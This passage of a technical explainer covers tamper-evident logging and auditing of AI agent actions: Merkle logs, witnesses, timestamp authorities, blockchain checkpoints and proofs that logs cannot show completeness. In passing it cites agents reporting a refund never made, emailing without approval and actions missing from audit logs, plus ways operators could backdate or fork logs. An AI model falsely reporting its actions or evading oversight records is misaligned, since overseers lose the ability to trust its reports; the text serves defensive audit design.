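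A fork can be detected only by comparing versions of the log. If the lawyer and the regulator each hold a signed checkpoint for the same number of records and the roots differ, the two signatures prove that the airline signed conflicting histories. Cox adds that the lie is hard to maintain, because each reader will accept only later versions that extend the one they have already seen. The airline has to keep the two logs separate forever and never mix up which reader gets which. Once somebody compares the checkpoints, the airline's only excuse is that someone stole its key.

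Most customers and regulators will never compare checkpoints, so several logging projects give the job to witnesses. A witness is a server, run by someone other than the log's operator, that stores the latest checkpoint it has accepted from each log. When the log has grown, its operator sends the witness the new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the old one. If the proof is valid, the witness adds its signature to the new checkpoint and stores it as the latest. Otherwise, it does not sign. The witness does not need access to the log's records, and the exchange takes a few hundred to a few thousand bytes.

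Readers then accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. In an early specification from Sigsum, a project that builds public logs of digital signatures, each reader sets this rule, for example by requiring a minimum number of signatures from a list of ten named witnesses. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness won't do. With ten witnesses and the same minimum, the airline could show one history to three witnesses and a different history to three others, and both checkpoints would be accepted.

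The same problem arises if two readers rely on different witnesses. A contributor to Sigsum's mailing list describes a log whose user and monitor trust entirely separate sets of witnesses. The log could then show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. A regulator and a customer who want protection from a split view should therefore agree to trust some of the same witnesses.

Schneier and Kelsey proposed a simpler version in 1998, in which logging machines exchange the current ends of their hash chains and each writes the other's into its own log. To rewrite its history, a machine would then have to get the others to rewrite theirs. Two airlines or two agent platforms could do this without a central service, though they might help hide each other's changes.

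### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. A browser recognises a genuine website by its certificate, a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for the airline's website to a fraudster, browsers will accept the fake site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public append-only logs, and a browser can refuse a certificate that is in none of them. According to Cox, Google Chrome was refusing such certificates in 2019 if they were of a type that involves a stricter identity check.

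According to the IETF's specification, the logs help interested parties, especially the owner of the name on a certificate, find out if it was issued wrongly, but they don't prevent it from being issued. The airline can search the logs for certificates in its name and will recognise one it never requested. Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates, according to Zhang, so Merkle logs almost certainly work at a scale far beyond what one company's agents produce.

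Agent logs lack two of the conditions that make public monitoring work for certificate logs. Certificates are already public, whereas an airline can't publish its customers' refund records. Each certificate also has an owner with a reason to look for fakes, while an airline customer can recognise errors only in the few agent records about their own case.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) as a generalisation of Certificate Transparency beyond certificates. The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is the entry level of the IETF's formal standards. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its own published admission rules, adds the statement to its log, and returns a receipt, here a signed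 proof of inclusion that anyone with the service's public key can check offline. The service must keep the log append-only, show everyone the same sequence, and retain enough information for auditors to repeat the admission checks.

The document was written with software supply chains in mind, but a statement can have any content, and the issuer can encrypt it or submit only a hash. For the email of 4 March, the firm that runs the agent would be the issuer and Sahu's action receipt would be the statement. The transparency service's receipt would then prove that the firm had registered the action receipt, without revealing the email's recipient. The architecture does not specify how a service prevents a split view, but it mentions trusted hardware, agreement between several computers and cryptographic evidence as options. It also acknowledges that a dishonest issuer can still register a false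 statement, though registration makes the issuer answerable for it later.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a way to avoid registering each of the thousands of records an agent can produce in a day. The operator keeps the records and the log, and sends only checkpoints to witnesses or SCITT services. Each checkpoint contains the log's size, a commitment to its contents, and the same two values from the previous checkpoint. A witness compares those previous values with the last checkpoint it accepted. If they differ, the witness must treat the difference as evidence that someone altered the log, and the operator may not simply try again.

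Mih also deals with truncation. The operator declares a maximum time between checkpoints, such as an hour. If the airline cuts off the end of its log, the next checkpoint either conflicts with the last one or doesn't arrive on time, and the witness can detect both. This doesn't protect records added since the last witnessed checkpoint, and the draft forbids operators to claim that it does.

A service that accepts and timestamps Mih's checkpoints without comparing them proves only that they existed by a certain time, so an operator could register checkpoints from two conflicting logs there. A buyer who hears that a log is "witnessed" should ask whether the witness checks continuity and who runs it, since Mih counts a witness run by the operator as only a copy. Even an independent witness that checks continuity can't detect another log that the operator never shows to anyone.

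### The Agent Flight Recorder

The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues presented in September 2026 puts most of these techniques together for agents, with a public blockchain in place of witnesses. It records eight things about each action:

- **Intent:** the tool and arguments that the model proposed
- **Policy evaluation:** the rules that checked the proposal, their version and their verdicts
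- **Human approval:** who approved the action, when, and what the approver saw on the screen
- **Execution:** the exact command or call that ran
- **Effects:** the returned value, the resulting change or the error
- **Context provenance:** the documents and earlier results that the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or a live system
- **Code provenance:** hashes of the agent's program, tools and add-ons
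- **Delegation provenance:** the agent that requested the action, if there was one, with a link to the event in that agent's log

This is much more than the formats by Sharif and Sahu require. Recording intent separately from execution would show whether an email's recipient changed between proposal and sending, and the effects field would hold the payment tool's "failed" result. The recorder omits the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

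The recorder links the events in a hash chain and, after every 100 events, builds a Merkle tree over them. Such a batch is an epoch. If M_t is the root of the tree for epoch *t*, the recorder computes an epoch root that also covers the previous epoch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

The sign ‖ means the software joins the two values before hashing them. For the first epoch, a string of zeros replaces the missing earlier root. The recorder sends R_t and a hash of R_{t−1} to a small program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. If the operator later removes an epoch, the next one no longer matches the one before it. A verifier with one event and its Merkle proof can recompute R_t and look it up on the blockchain without asking the operator.

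Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. They switched the layers on one after another to see which layer caught what:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
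| Present a forked log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, because no later event follows to expose the change. There were no false alarms. But the perfect scores depend on the test attacker not recomputing the later hashes. If the attacker had done so, as the airline employee did above, the hash chain alone would have missed the changes at every position. The Merkle layer likewise catches a changed last event only if the attacker can't replace the stored tree, and the paper acknowledges that detecting truncation after a takeover requires a copy on another machine. The fork result is the most informative, because only the outside checkpoint detected a conflicting history.

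The recorder is fast enough for practical use. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. These figures are totals, although the paper describes them as what the system "adds". Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the recorder adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction, which a real system could do in the background.

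With one checkpoint per epoch of 100 events, sending the checkpoints for 100,000 events to a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain would cost $2.30, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices, so the actual cost will vary with the market. At one event per second, a new event could go up to 100 seconds without outside protection. Epochs of 10 events would reduce this to 10 seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

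Almost all the tests used synthetic events. The only real data came from five runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, and the recorder's overhead followed a similar pattern on them. The paper also tested how well investigators could search the records. A keyword search of the plain log for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct match. This comparison somewhat overstates the recorder's advantage, since most companies would use better tools than a keyword search. The design explicitly does not aim for completeness, so these results don't cover actions that never reach the recorder.

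### Where to keep the checkpoints

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for putting checkpoints on a public blockchain because the two sides of a dispute then need not have agreed on anything beforehand. A transparency log helps only if both sides accept its operator. Both must also accept a timestamp authority, which signs a hash together with the time, for its signature to help. Anyone can read a public blockchain, and the checkpoints stay there if the agent's operator goes out of business.

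They don't recommend it for everyone. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. A transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have already chosen an auditor.

| Place | What the reader has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's write-once storage | The operator and the device | The operator can present a different device, or none |
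| Files of the other party | That party's record-keeping | In a dispute, each side may accuse the other of forgery unless the checkpoint is signed |
| Transparency log with witnesses | That enough witnesses are honest and independent | Both sides have to accept the log and some of the same witnesses |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and doesn't reverse old entries | Fees, delays and the need to know which entries belong to the operator |

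Write-once storage is the only one of these that physically stops someone from overwriting old records, but Crosby and Wallach objected in their conference slides that its security depends on the device working correctly. Outsiders face the further problem that the operator owns the device. Brömme, who also favours blockchains, likewise argues that any append-only log the operator runs alone may reveal tampering but still requires readers to trust the operator.

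A verifier has to know which program on the blockchain, and which sender, belong to the airline's recorder, so the claim that a blockchain needs no prior agreement is too strong. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the operator publish this information in a signed document. However, an airline could give the lawyer one such document and the regulator another, which would recreate the split view. The blockchain also doesn't store the records, so if the airline loses or withholds them, the lawyer has only 32 bytes that prove only that some log existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured blockchain fees but built none of the alternatives, so their cost comparison is incomplete.

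For most agent logs, witnesses seem a better choice than a blockchain. A company that buys an agent service already signs a contract with the operator, and the contract can name three or four witnesses. A blockchain has an advantage when organisations that have never dealt with each other have a dispute because one's agent passed a task to the other's.

The operator also has to decide how often to send checkpoints. Brömme suggests committing high-impact events, such as approvals, data transfers and calls to outside tools, immediately and individually, and committing routine messages in batches. An airline, for example, could send a checkpoint after every refund and one per hour for everything else.

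## What a timestamp proves

The time in an agent's record, such as the 10:02:14 for the email of 4 March, comes from the clock on the computer running the recorder. Whoever controls that computer can set the clock wrong or write a different time into the record. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) calls such a field a "locally asserted event time" and adds a separate field that points to outside evidence of when the record existed.

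Outside evidence can set both an earliest and a latest limit on the true time, and Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) state the principle for each in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. To show that a document existed before a certain moment, its owner must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe, such as publishing the document's hash. If a newspaper prints the hash of the airline's refund record on 5 March, the airline must have written the record by then, because nobody can construct a record to fit a hash already in print.

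To show that a document was created after a certain moment, it has to contain something that nobody could have predicted before then. A photograph of someone holding a newspaper can't be older than the newspaper. A record can include the hash of the newest block on a public blockchain for the same purpose. If the record contains a value that first became public at time S, and its own hash became public at time T, then:

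S ≤ time at which the record was finished ≤ T

The later limit, T, exposes backdating. The earlier limit, S, exposes records written in advance, such as a stack of approvals that an employee prepares in the morning for the agent to use all day. But S is easier to get around, because the employee could write the approvals in the morning and add a fresh public value to each one in the afternoon before hashing it. S therefore shows only that the record was finished after that time, and its wording could be older. For this reason, Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, advise generally treating a timestamp only as evidence that a document has not been backdated.

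### Backdating with a dishonest service

The simplest timestamping service receives a hash, adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. This works if the service is honest, but the airline could bribe it to sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta designed two schemes that make backdating hard even when the service is dishonest.

The first scheme links each request to the one before. Suppose the airline's hash is request number 5,001:

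1. The service sends the airline a signed certificate. It contains the request's number, the time, the airline's client number, the hash, and linking information from request 5,000.
2. When request 5,002 arrives, perhaps from a pharmacy, the service tells the airline which client sent it.
3. Anyone who later doubts the airline's certificate can ask the pharmacy for its own certificate, which must contain the airline's hash. The doubter can then go on to the client after the pharmacy, and so on.

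For request *n*, with time t, client number id and hash y, the certificate C and linking information L are:

```
C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n)
L_n = (t_(n-1), id_(n-1), y_(n-1), H(L_(n-1)))
```

Suppose that on 12 March the airline and the service agree to produce a certificate dated 5 March. The service can sign one, but the clients who came next on 5 March already hold certificates that contain a different hash where the new record's should be. To fit the new record in, the conspirators would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The service can't date a record into the future either, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that it hasn't received yet. Haber and Stornetta admit that the conspirators could still invent a chain of fake certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

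The linked scheme depends on clients keeping their certificates. A variant reduces this dependence by linking each request to several earlier ones, so that a challenger can ask any of the next several clients. The scheme also dates a record only to some time between the requests before and after it, so a service with two requests a day would date it very roughly.

The second scheme does without a central service. The airline feeds its record's hash into a public random-number generator, which turns it into a list of *k* other clients. Each of them signs the hash together with the current time, and the *k* signatures form the timestamp. The airline can't choose friendly co-signers, because the hash determines who they are. To backdate a record, it would have to keep changing the record until the hash happened to select only clients willing to lie. If a fraction ε of the clients is dishonest,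 the average number of attempts is:

(1/ε)^k

If one client in ten is dishonest and a timestamp needs ten co-signers, a forger needs about ten billion attempts. A modern graphics card can make that many in seconds, though the number may have seemed safe in 1991. Twenty co-signers would raise it to 10²⁰, which would take the same card centuries. Haber and Stornetta add that the forger also needs a plausible document for each attempt, but this does little to protect agent records, which often contain a random value that the forger can change freely. The scheme's practical drawback is that many clients have to be online and answer at once.

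Companies took up the linked scheme. Bayer and colleagues improved it by combining many requests in a Merkle tree and suggested printing the root in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. According to the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and publishes its hashes in the New York Times. Printing the hash also exposes a fake chain of certificates, because the chain doesn't lead to the printed hash. Readers still have to trust that the newspaper printed the same hash in every copy.

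### An exchange with a timestamp authority

A timestamp authority works like the simple signing service. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the standard way of talking to one, which engineers usually call RFC 3161. Suppose the firm that runs the email agent sends the authority a checkpoint of its log at 11:00. With invented values, the main fields are:

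```
REQUEST
  hash algorithm   SHA-256
  hash             4be1...7c
  nonce            8841...09

TOKEN
  hash algorithm   SHA-256
  hash             4be1...7c
  time             20260304110000Z
  accuracy         1 second
  serial number    730112
  policy           1.3.6...4
  nonce            8841...09
  signature        e09a...51
```

The nonce is a large random number that the firm uses only once, so an attacker can't pass off an old reply as a new one. The policy number identifies the rules under which the authority issues tokens. The authority receives only the hash and may check only its length, so it learns nothing about the emails. It also leaves the requester's name out of the token. The token therefore shows when the hash existed, but not whose it was.

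The firm then has to verify the token's signature, confirm that the hash and algorithm are the ones it sent, and compare the time with its own clock or the nonce with its request. It should also check that the policy is acceptable and that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate, the document that ties the signing key to the authority. A firm that stores tokens without checking them may discover during a dispute that it stamped the wrong file.

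The accuracy field gives the maximum difference between the stated time and the true time. A draft of the rules for timestamp authorities from ETSI (2025), a European standards body, requires an accuracy of one second or better. An authority that detects its clock drifting out of synchronization has to stop issuing tokens.

Accuracy matters most when the order of two events is in dispute. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, a reader can tell which of two tokens came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. In Zhao's teaching case, the approval came at 10:02:11 and the email at 10:02:14. If each had its own token with an accuracy of one second, the three-second gap would be enough to show which token came first, but a gap of 1.5 seconds would be too short.

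RFC 3161 does not protect against a dishonest timestamping authority, which can sign a token with any time it chooses. Getting tokens from two unrelated authorities is an easy precaution, because both would have to lie for a false time to go unnoticed.

### When the authority's key expires or leaks

Timestamp tokens depend on a signing key that will not last forever. When an authority retires a key that never leaked, it revokes the key's certificate. Tokens it issued before the revocation remain valid if it states the reason, but otherwise readers have to treat all tokens signed with that key as invalid.

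A leaked key is worse, because a thief can sign tokens with any date, including dates from before the theft. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust any token signed with that key, even a genuine one. The authority's list of issued tokens or a second token from another authority may help to separate genuine tokens from forged ones.

Ordinary expiry of a certificate also causes trouble, because the issuer then usually stops reporting whether anyone revoked it, and a reader can no longer be sure that the key was safe. ETSI gives an example in which the authority signs with a key for only one year but the public key stays valid for four, so even a token signed on the last day has three years of validity left.

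An operator that needs its evidence to outlast a timestamp has to get a new timestamp, made with a newer key or algorithm, while the old one is still secure. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed before anyone could forge it, so the original date remains valid.

Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing timestamps in 1991, but they stamped only the old certificate. They acknowledged in the paper with Bayer that this was a mistake, because the new timestamp has to cover the document and the certificate together. Suppose the airline renews only the certificate for its "failed" refund record, and researchers later break the old hash function. If the airline can then construct a "succeeded" record with the same old hash, that record will fit the old certificate, and the renewed timestamp will appear to confirm it. If the new timestamp also covers the original record, under a newer hash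 function, the substitute fails the check. The operator therefore has to keep the original records, since it can't renew their timestamps properly from the old hashes alone.

### Qualified timestamps in EU law

Under the European Union's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, a court may not reject a timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or not "qualified". If the timestamp is qualified, the court must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the stamped data are intact, so in practice the other side has to produce evidence against it.

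A qualified timestamp must bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably prevents undetected changes to the data. It must also use an accurate clock linked to Coordinated Universal Time and carry the signature or seal of a qualified trust service provider (a company approved by a national supervisor) or an equivalent safeguard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) names two ETSI standards for these requirements, including the final version of the rules on clocks. Supervisors presume that a provider that follows the standards meets the requirements, but providers may show compliance in other ways. A timestamp token can contain a statement that it is qualified, but ETSI warns that this is only a claim, and readers should look the provider up in the official EU lists.

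The presumption covers only what the provider stamped. If the firm has a qualified timestamp on its 11:00 checkpoint, the law presumes that the checkpoint existed at 11:00, but not that the time of 10:02:14 inside one of the records is accurate.

### An hour in which to backdate

Suppose the firm sends a checkpoint to a timestamp authority every hour. The agent emails the document at 10:02:14 without anyone's approval. An employee notices at 10:40, writes an approval dated 10:02:11, inserts it before the email's record and recomputes the hashes that follow. The 11:00 checkpoint covers the rewritten log, and every later check succeeds. The firm has almost 58 minutes after the email to rewrite its record or backdate an approval without leaving evidence.

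The 11:00 token sets only the later limit, so somebody could have written the record the day before and held it back. The firm can set the earlier limit at no extra cost by writing each token into the log as soon as it arrives. Nobody without the authority's key could have predicted the signature on the 10:00 token, and each later record depends on that token through the hash chain. The table shows how the limits narrow, ignoring the tokens' one-second accuracy.

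| Evidence | Written no earlier than | Written no later than |
|---|---|---|
| The record's own time field | No limit | No limit |
| Token at 11:00 | No limit | 11:00:00 |
| Hourly tokens, each written into the log | 10:00:00 | 11:00:00 |
| Tokens every minute, each written into the log | 10:02:00 | 10:03:00 |

With a token every minute, the employee who notices the problem at 10:40 is 37 minutes too late. Brömme notes that more frequent commitments also reveal more to outsiders about when the agent is busy.

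It also matters whether the operator sends checkpoints by the clock or by the number of records. An agent that produces ten events an hour would need ten hours to fill one of the 100-event batches that Bindschaedler and colleagues use. A fixed schedule avoids this delay, as long as a witness notices late checkpoints.

### Response times and reporting deadlines

A response time is the difference between two times, so the uncertainty in both affects it. Suppose an airline's log shows that a complaint arrived at 09:50:20 and the agent replied at 10:02:14, just under 12 minutes later. If the log contains hourly tokens, they show only that the airline made the first record between 09:00 and 10:00 and the second between 10:00 and 11:00, so the gap could be anything from zero to two hours. With tokens every minute, the gap is between 11 and 13 minutes. An airline that promises replies within 15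 minutes could support its claim with tokens every minute but not with hourly ones.

Random clock errors tend to cancel out when averaged over thousands of complaints, but an airline that adjusts its times will adjust them all in its own favour, so the average will still be biased.

Even frequent tokens show only roughly when the airline wrote the records. The airline can make its responses look faster by dating the reply too early or the complaint too late. Tokens expose a reply dated too early, but not a complaint that the airline leaves in a queue for an hour before creating the "complaint received" record just before the agent answers.

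The same weakness affects the time to report an incident. Suppose a contract gives an operator 24 hours from discovery to tell its customer about a data leak. The operator's staff learn of a leak on Monday, write a discovery record on Wednesday and report the leak an hour later. The record's timestamp is genuine and the customer knows when the report arrived, so the records show a delay of only one hour, even though the operator missed the deadline. *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage* (Oprea and Bowers) notes that timestamps prevent backdating but not forward-dating, since a user can have the same document stamped again later.

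Their remedy is an archive that can also prove a document was absent. At the end of each round, which might be a day, a company's server sends an outside party a short commitment to all the documents archived so far. An auditor can then ask for proof that a particular document was not in the archive before Wednesday. If the operator had archived the discovery record on Monday, it couldn't provide that proof. But the archive finds documents by their hashes, so if the operator changed one character of the record on Wednesday, it could prove that the new version was absent before, and the auditor wouldn't detect the reuse this way.

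### How exact block times are

A public blockchain can replace the timestamp authority. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a program that stores each checkpoint with the time of its block, the batch of transactions that the network added together. According to Brömme, this shows that the checkpoint existed by the time the network included it or, on a stricter reading, by the time the network treats the block as final. It doesn't show when the operator created the checkpoint or any record it covers.

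Block times can be inexact. On Bitcoin, the computer that produces a block also sets its time. Other computers accept any time that is later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks, which is typically about an hour behind, and no more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. A Bitcoin block can therefore show that a checkpoint existed on a particular day, but not at a particular minute. Ethereum's block times are much more precise because they follow fixed 12-second slots. Many of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum rely on a single computer to order transactions, so their block times depend partly on whoever runs that computer.

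Blockchains are more convenient for setting the earlier limit on when a record was made. A recorder can copy the latest block's hash into each record without permission, and because nobody can predict the hash of a future block, the record must have been completed after that block was. For response times and deadlines, a timestamp authority with a one-second clock is usually the better choice for the later limit, and a block hash can supply the earlier one.

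### The event behind the record

The limits so far apply to the record, and the event may have happened at another time. Haber and Stornetta describe one way to tie the two together by making the timestamp part of the event. A telephone switch could refuse to connect a call until it receives linking information from the previous call, which would set an earliest and a latest time for each call. A gateway could similarly hold back each agent's tool call until it receives a timestamp token for the call's log entry. The token would then show that the gateway released the call no earlier than the stamped time, but not that an email sent this way reached anyone.

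Timestamping records promptly makes some lies harder. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps every document on the day it is created, so that by the time the company learns which documents are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. Prompt timestamping would help the customer with the missing $686 if the airline's log had recorded the payment tool's "failed" result, because the airline had no reason to change that entry until the complaint arrived a week later.

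A timestamp doesn't help if the record was false from the start. When an airline's agent reports a refund it never made, it writes the false sentence during the run, before any timestamp exists. If the airline stamps that record within a second, the timestamp token will still pass every check for years.

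## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

Hashes, checkpoints and timestamps protect a record once it is written. They don't show that the record was true when it was written, or that every event was recorded. Suppose a firm uses an agent to email documents, claims that "a person approves every external email", and offers a signed, hash-chained log as proof. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that such a log can never confirm the claim on its own.

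### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads a record. The firm's claim specifies none of them, so Zhao rewrites it in the teaching case about the email agent. Zhao made up all the records in that case and ran no agent.

| What the claim must specify | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3 |
| Actions and period | All emails the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, if they had an attachment |
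| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of permissions, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | When the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable |

Under P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission from the authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and doesn't require a separate approval for each email. A buyer who had read only the original would probably not expect either exception.

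The method comes from auditing. Before accepting an engagement, an auditor checks that suitable criteria exist and that the evidence can be obtained. An auditor can tell that the claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test without reading any logs.

The decision rule allows three verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence shows that the records cover every email in the claim and that each one met the policy.
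- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one email broke the policy.
- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

The third verdict has a precedent in work on privacy law. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) treat each fact as true, false or unknown. Their program checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest to be checked when more records arrive. They estimated that it could fully check 17 of the 84 clauses on sending health information in the US privacy law HIPAA. Other clauses depend on facts that no log establishes, such as whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious.

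Nian and colleagues apply the same idea to single agent actions. They prove that a policy is undecidable if the relevant entries all lack a field needed to check it, no matter how many events the log contains. For example, if a log doesn't record recipients, it can't be used to determine whether an email met P-7. Zhao extends this to claims about many actions, which also require evidence that no action is missing.

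### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the agent's log for March lists two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only these two, or it may also have sent a third, *c*, without a grant or a log entry. The claim that every email met P-7 is true in the first case and false in the second.

Zhao calls a decision rule sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Let R(w) be the records that the rule reads in history w, and V the verdict it returns:

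```
R(w1) = R(w2),  so  V(R(w1)) = V(R(w2))
```

The rule takes the same records as input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable".

Tamper protection can't detect this omission because email *c* never entered the log. The hash chain, the signatures and any checkpoint held by a witness are the same in both histories. A witness can confirm that entries have only been added to the log, but not that the operator logged everything. An operator can exploit the same gap by submitting only its best runs to a ranking.

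If an agent complied with the policy all month, its log looks exactly like one that a dishonest operator could produce by omitting violations. An honest operator therefore needs other evidence that no violations were left out, such as the log of a gateway that every email has to pass through.

Approval records have the same problem. If only the agent's chat window records that somebody clicked "confirm", the records are also consistent with nobody having approved anything. If the server records a person's approval but not the recipient, the records are also consistent with the person having approved a different recipient. The grant therefore has to name both the recipient and the attachment.

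Soundness allows no wrong verdicts, whereas financial auditors need only a reasonable basis for their opinion. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lets them test a sample, but a sample easily misses a rare exception. If one of 1,000 emails lacked a grant, a random sample of 100 would have only a 10% chance of including it. *AS 1105* also lets auditors check every item when they can automate the test, which is usually possible with machine-readable logs.

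### The March emails in five states of evidence

Zhao's case takes the March claim through five states of evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant before sending | This email met P-7 |
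| C | For a second email, the agent's log has only a chat-window confirmation, the gateway shows the delivery, and the server's complete log has no grant | March claim contradicted |
| D | For a third email, the agent's log names no grant, and the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

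The auditor needs three matching records to clear the one email in State B, and would still have to match every other delivery in March before supporting the claim. In State C, a single email refutes the claim, even if other records are missing, because the claim covers every email that month.

The violation in State C is that the server has no grant for the email. The verdict is therefore correct only if the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved the grant. In State D the grant is also missing, but it may have been in the lost log, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

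This gives operators an incentive to lose logs. If the firm had also lost the server's log for State C, the verdict would have improved from contradicted to undecidable. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. A buyer could go further and write into the contract that undecidable cases count against the operator.

State E has three possible explanations: the agent sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so the firm could also have rewritten the whole chain. The gateway recorded only the account, which people share with the agent. If it had also recorded which program sent the email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent it. If the agent did send it and the server's log is complete, the missing grant would contradict the March claim.

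Auditors can find such gaps by testing for completeness. The accountancy body ACCA explains that this test starts from the supporting documents and looks for the entries in the books, while a test of occurrence starts from the entries and looks for the documents. In State E, an auditor who starts from the agent's log should find a delivery for each of its three entries and notice nothing wrong. An auditor who starts from the gateway's four deliveries will find that one has no entry in the log. An auditor who samples only from the operator's log will never find an omitted event, however large the sample.

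### What the proof assumes

In Zhao's model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave out actions but never invents any. Other teams run the server and the gateway, which accurately record what passes through them and which the audited party can't alter. Zhao also assumes that any approval the server records from a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is unrealistic, because Dai and colleagues made a harness log invented actions. Without that assumption, the proof that a log alone can't support the claim still holds, since a party that can invent entries has even more ways to produce the same log. But the claim becomes harder to contradict. In State C, the agent's own entry shows that the agent, not a person using its account, sent the email. If that entry could be invented, the auditor would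 need other evidence of who sent the email. Few operators would invent a violation, though an intruder might. Operators have more reason to invent successes, which can't make a claim about "every" email true but can raise a completion rate.

Dropping the assumption that independent writers are accurate weakens the evidence more. If the gateway misses some emails, one of them could be a violation, so the gateway's records no longer support the claim. If the server loses a grant, an email that complied looks like a violation. If an employee approves a grant on a colleague's unlocked computer, even State B has the wrong approver.

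The gateway and server also belong to the same firm as the agent. They are independent enough if the suspect is the agent or its team, but not if a customer suspects the whole firm. *AS 1105* generally treats evidence from outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it. If the company passes on electronic information from an outside source, the auditor should check whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent changes. In the refund dispute, a record the lawyer gets directly from the payment company is therefore better evidence than the airline's copy.

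### Records lost by accident

Logs can also lose entries by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make a tool call and stores each decision in a hash chain before answering. Over 70 runs with faults such as crashes and full disks, the service handled about 156,000 requests, and every decision it returned was in the log. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. In five runs with a database crash, 7 decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, yet every chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses by comparing the log with a list the client kept.

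Shaw also found that, in the 70 runs, 287 requests had a decision in the log but never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An auditor who assumes that every action logged as "allowed" was carried out could therefore count actions that never took place.

Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log had a similar gap in 2025. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, by the security company Pistachio, reports that Copilot sometimes opened a file and returned its contents without the log showing this. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log recorded the interaction but not the file's name. A company that searched its log for everyone who had read a certain file would have missed these cases.

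*HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering entries separately for each channel through which an agent acts, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbers. But an action that bypasses these channels never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

If several incomplete logs cover the same actions, an auditor can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Theodoro (2026) does this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, using a method that biologists also use to count animals. Suppose the activity logs contain 240 actions, and 180 of these (75%) also left a trace in the system's final state. The final state shows another 12 actions that the activity logs missed. If those 12 are also 75% of all the actions the logs missed, the logs missed 16 in total, and 4 actions appear in neither record.

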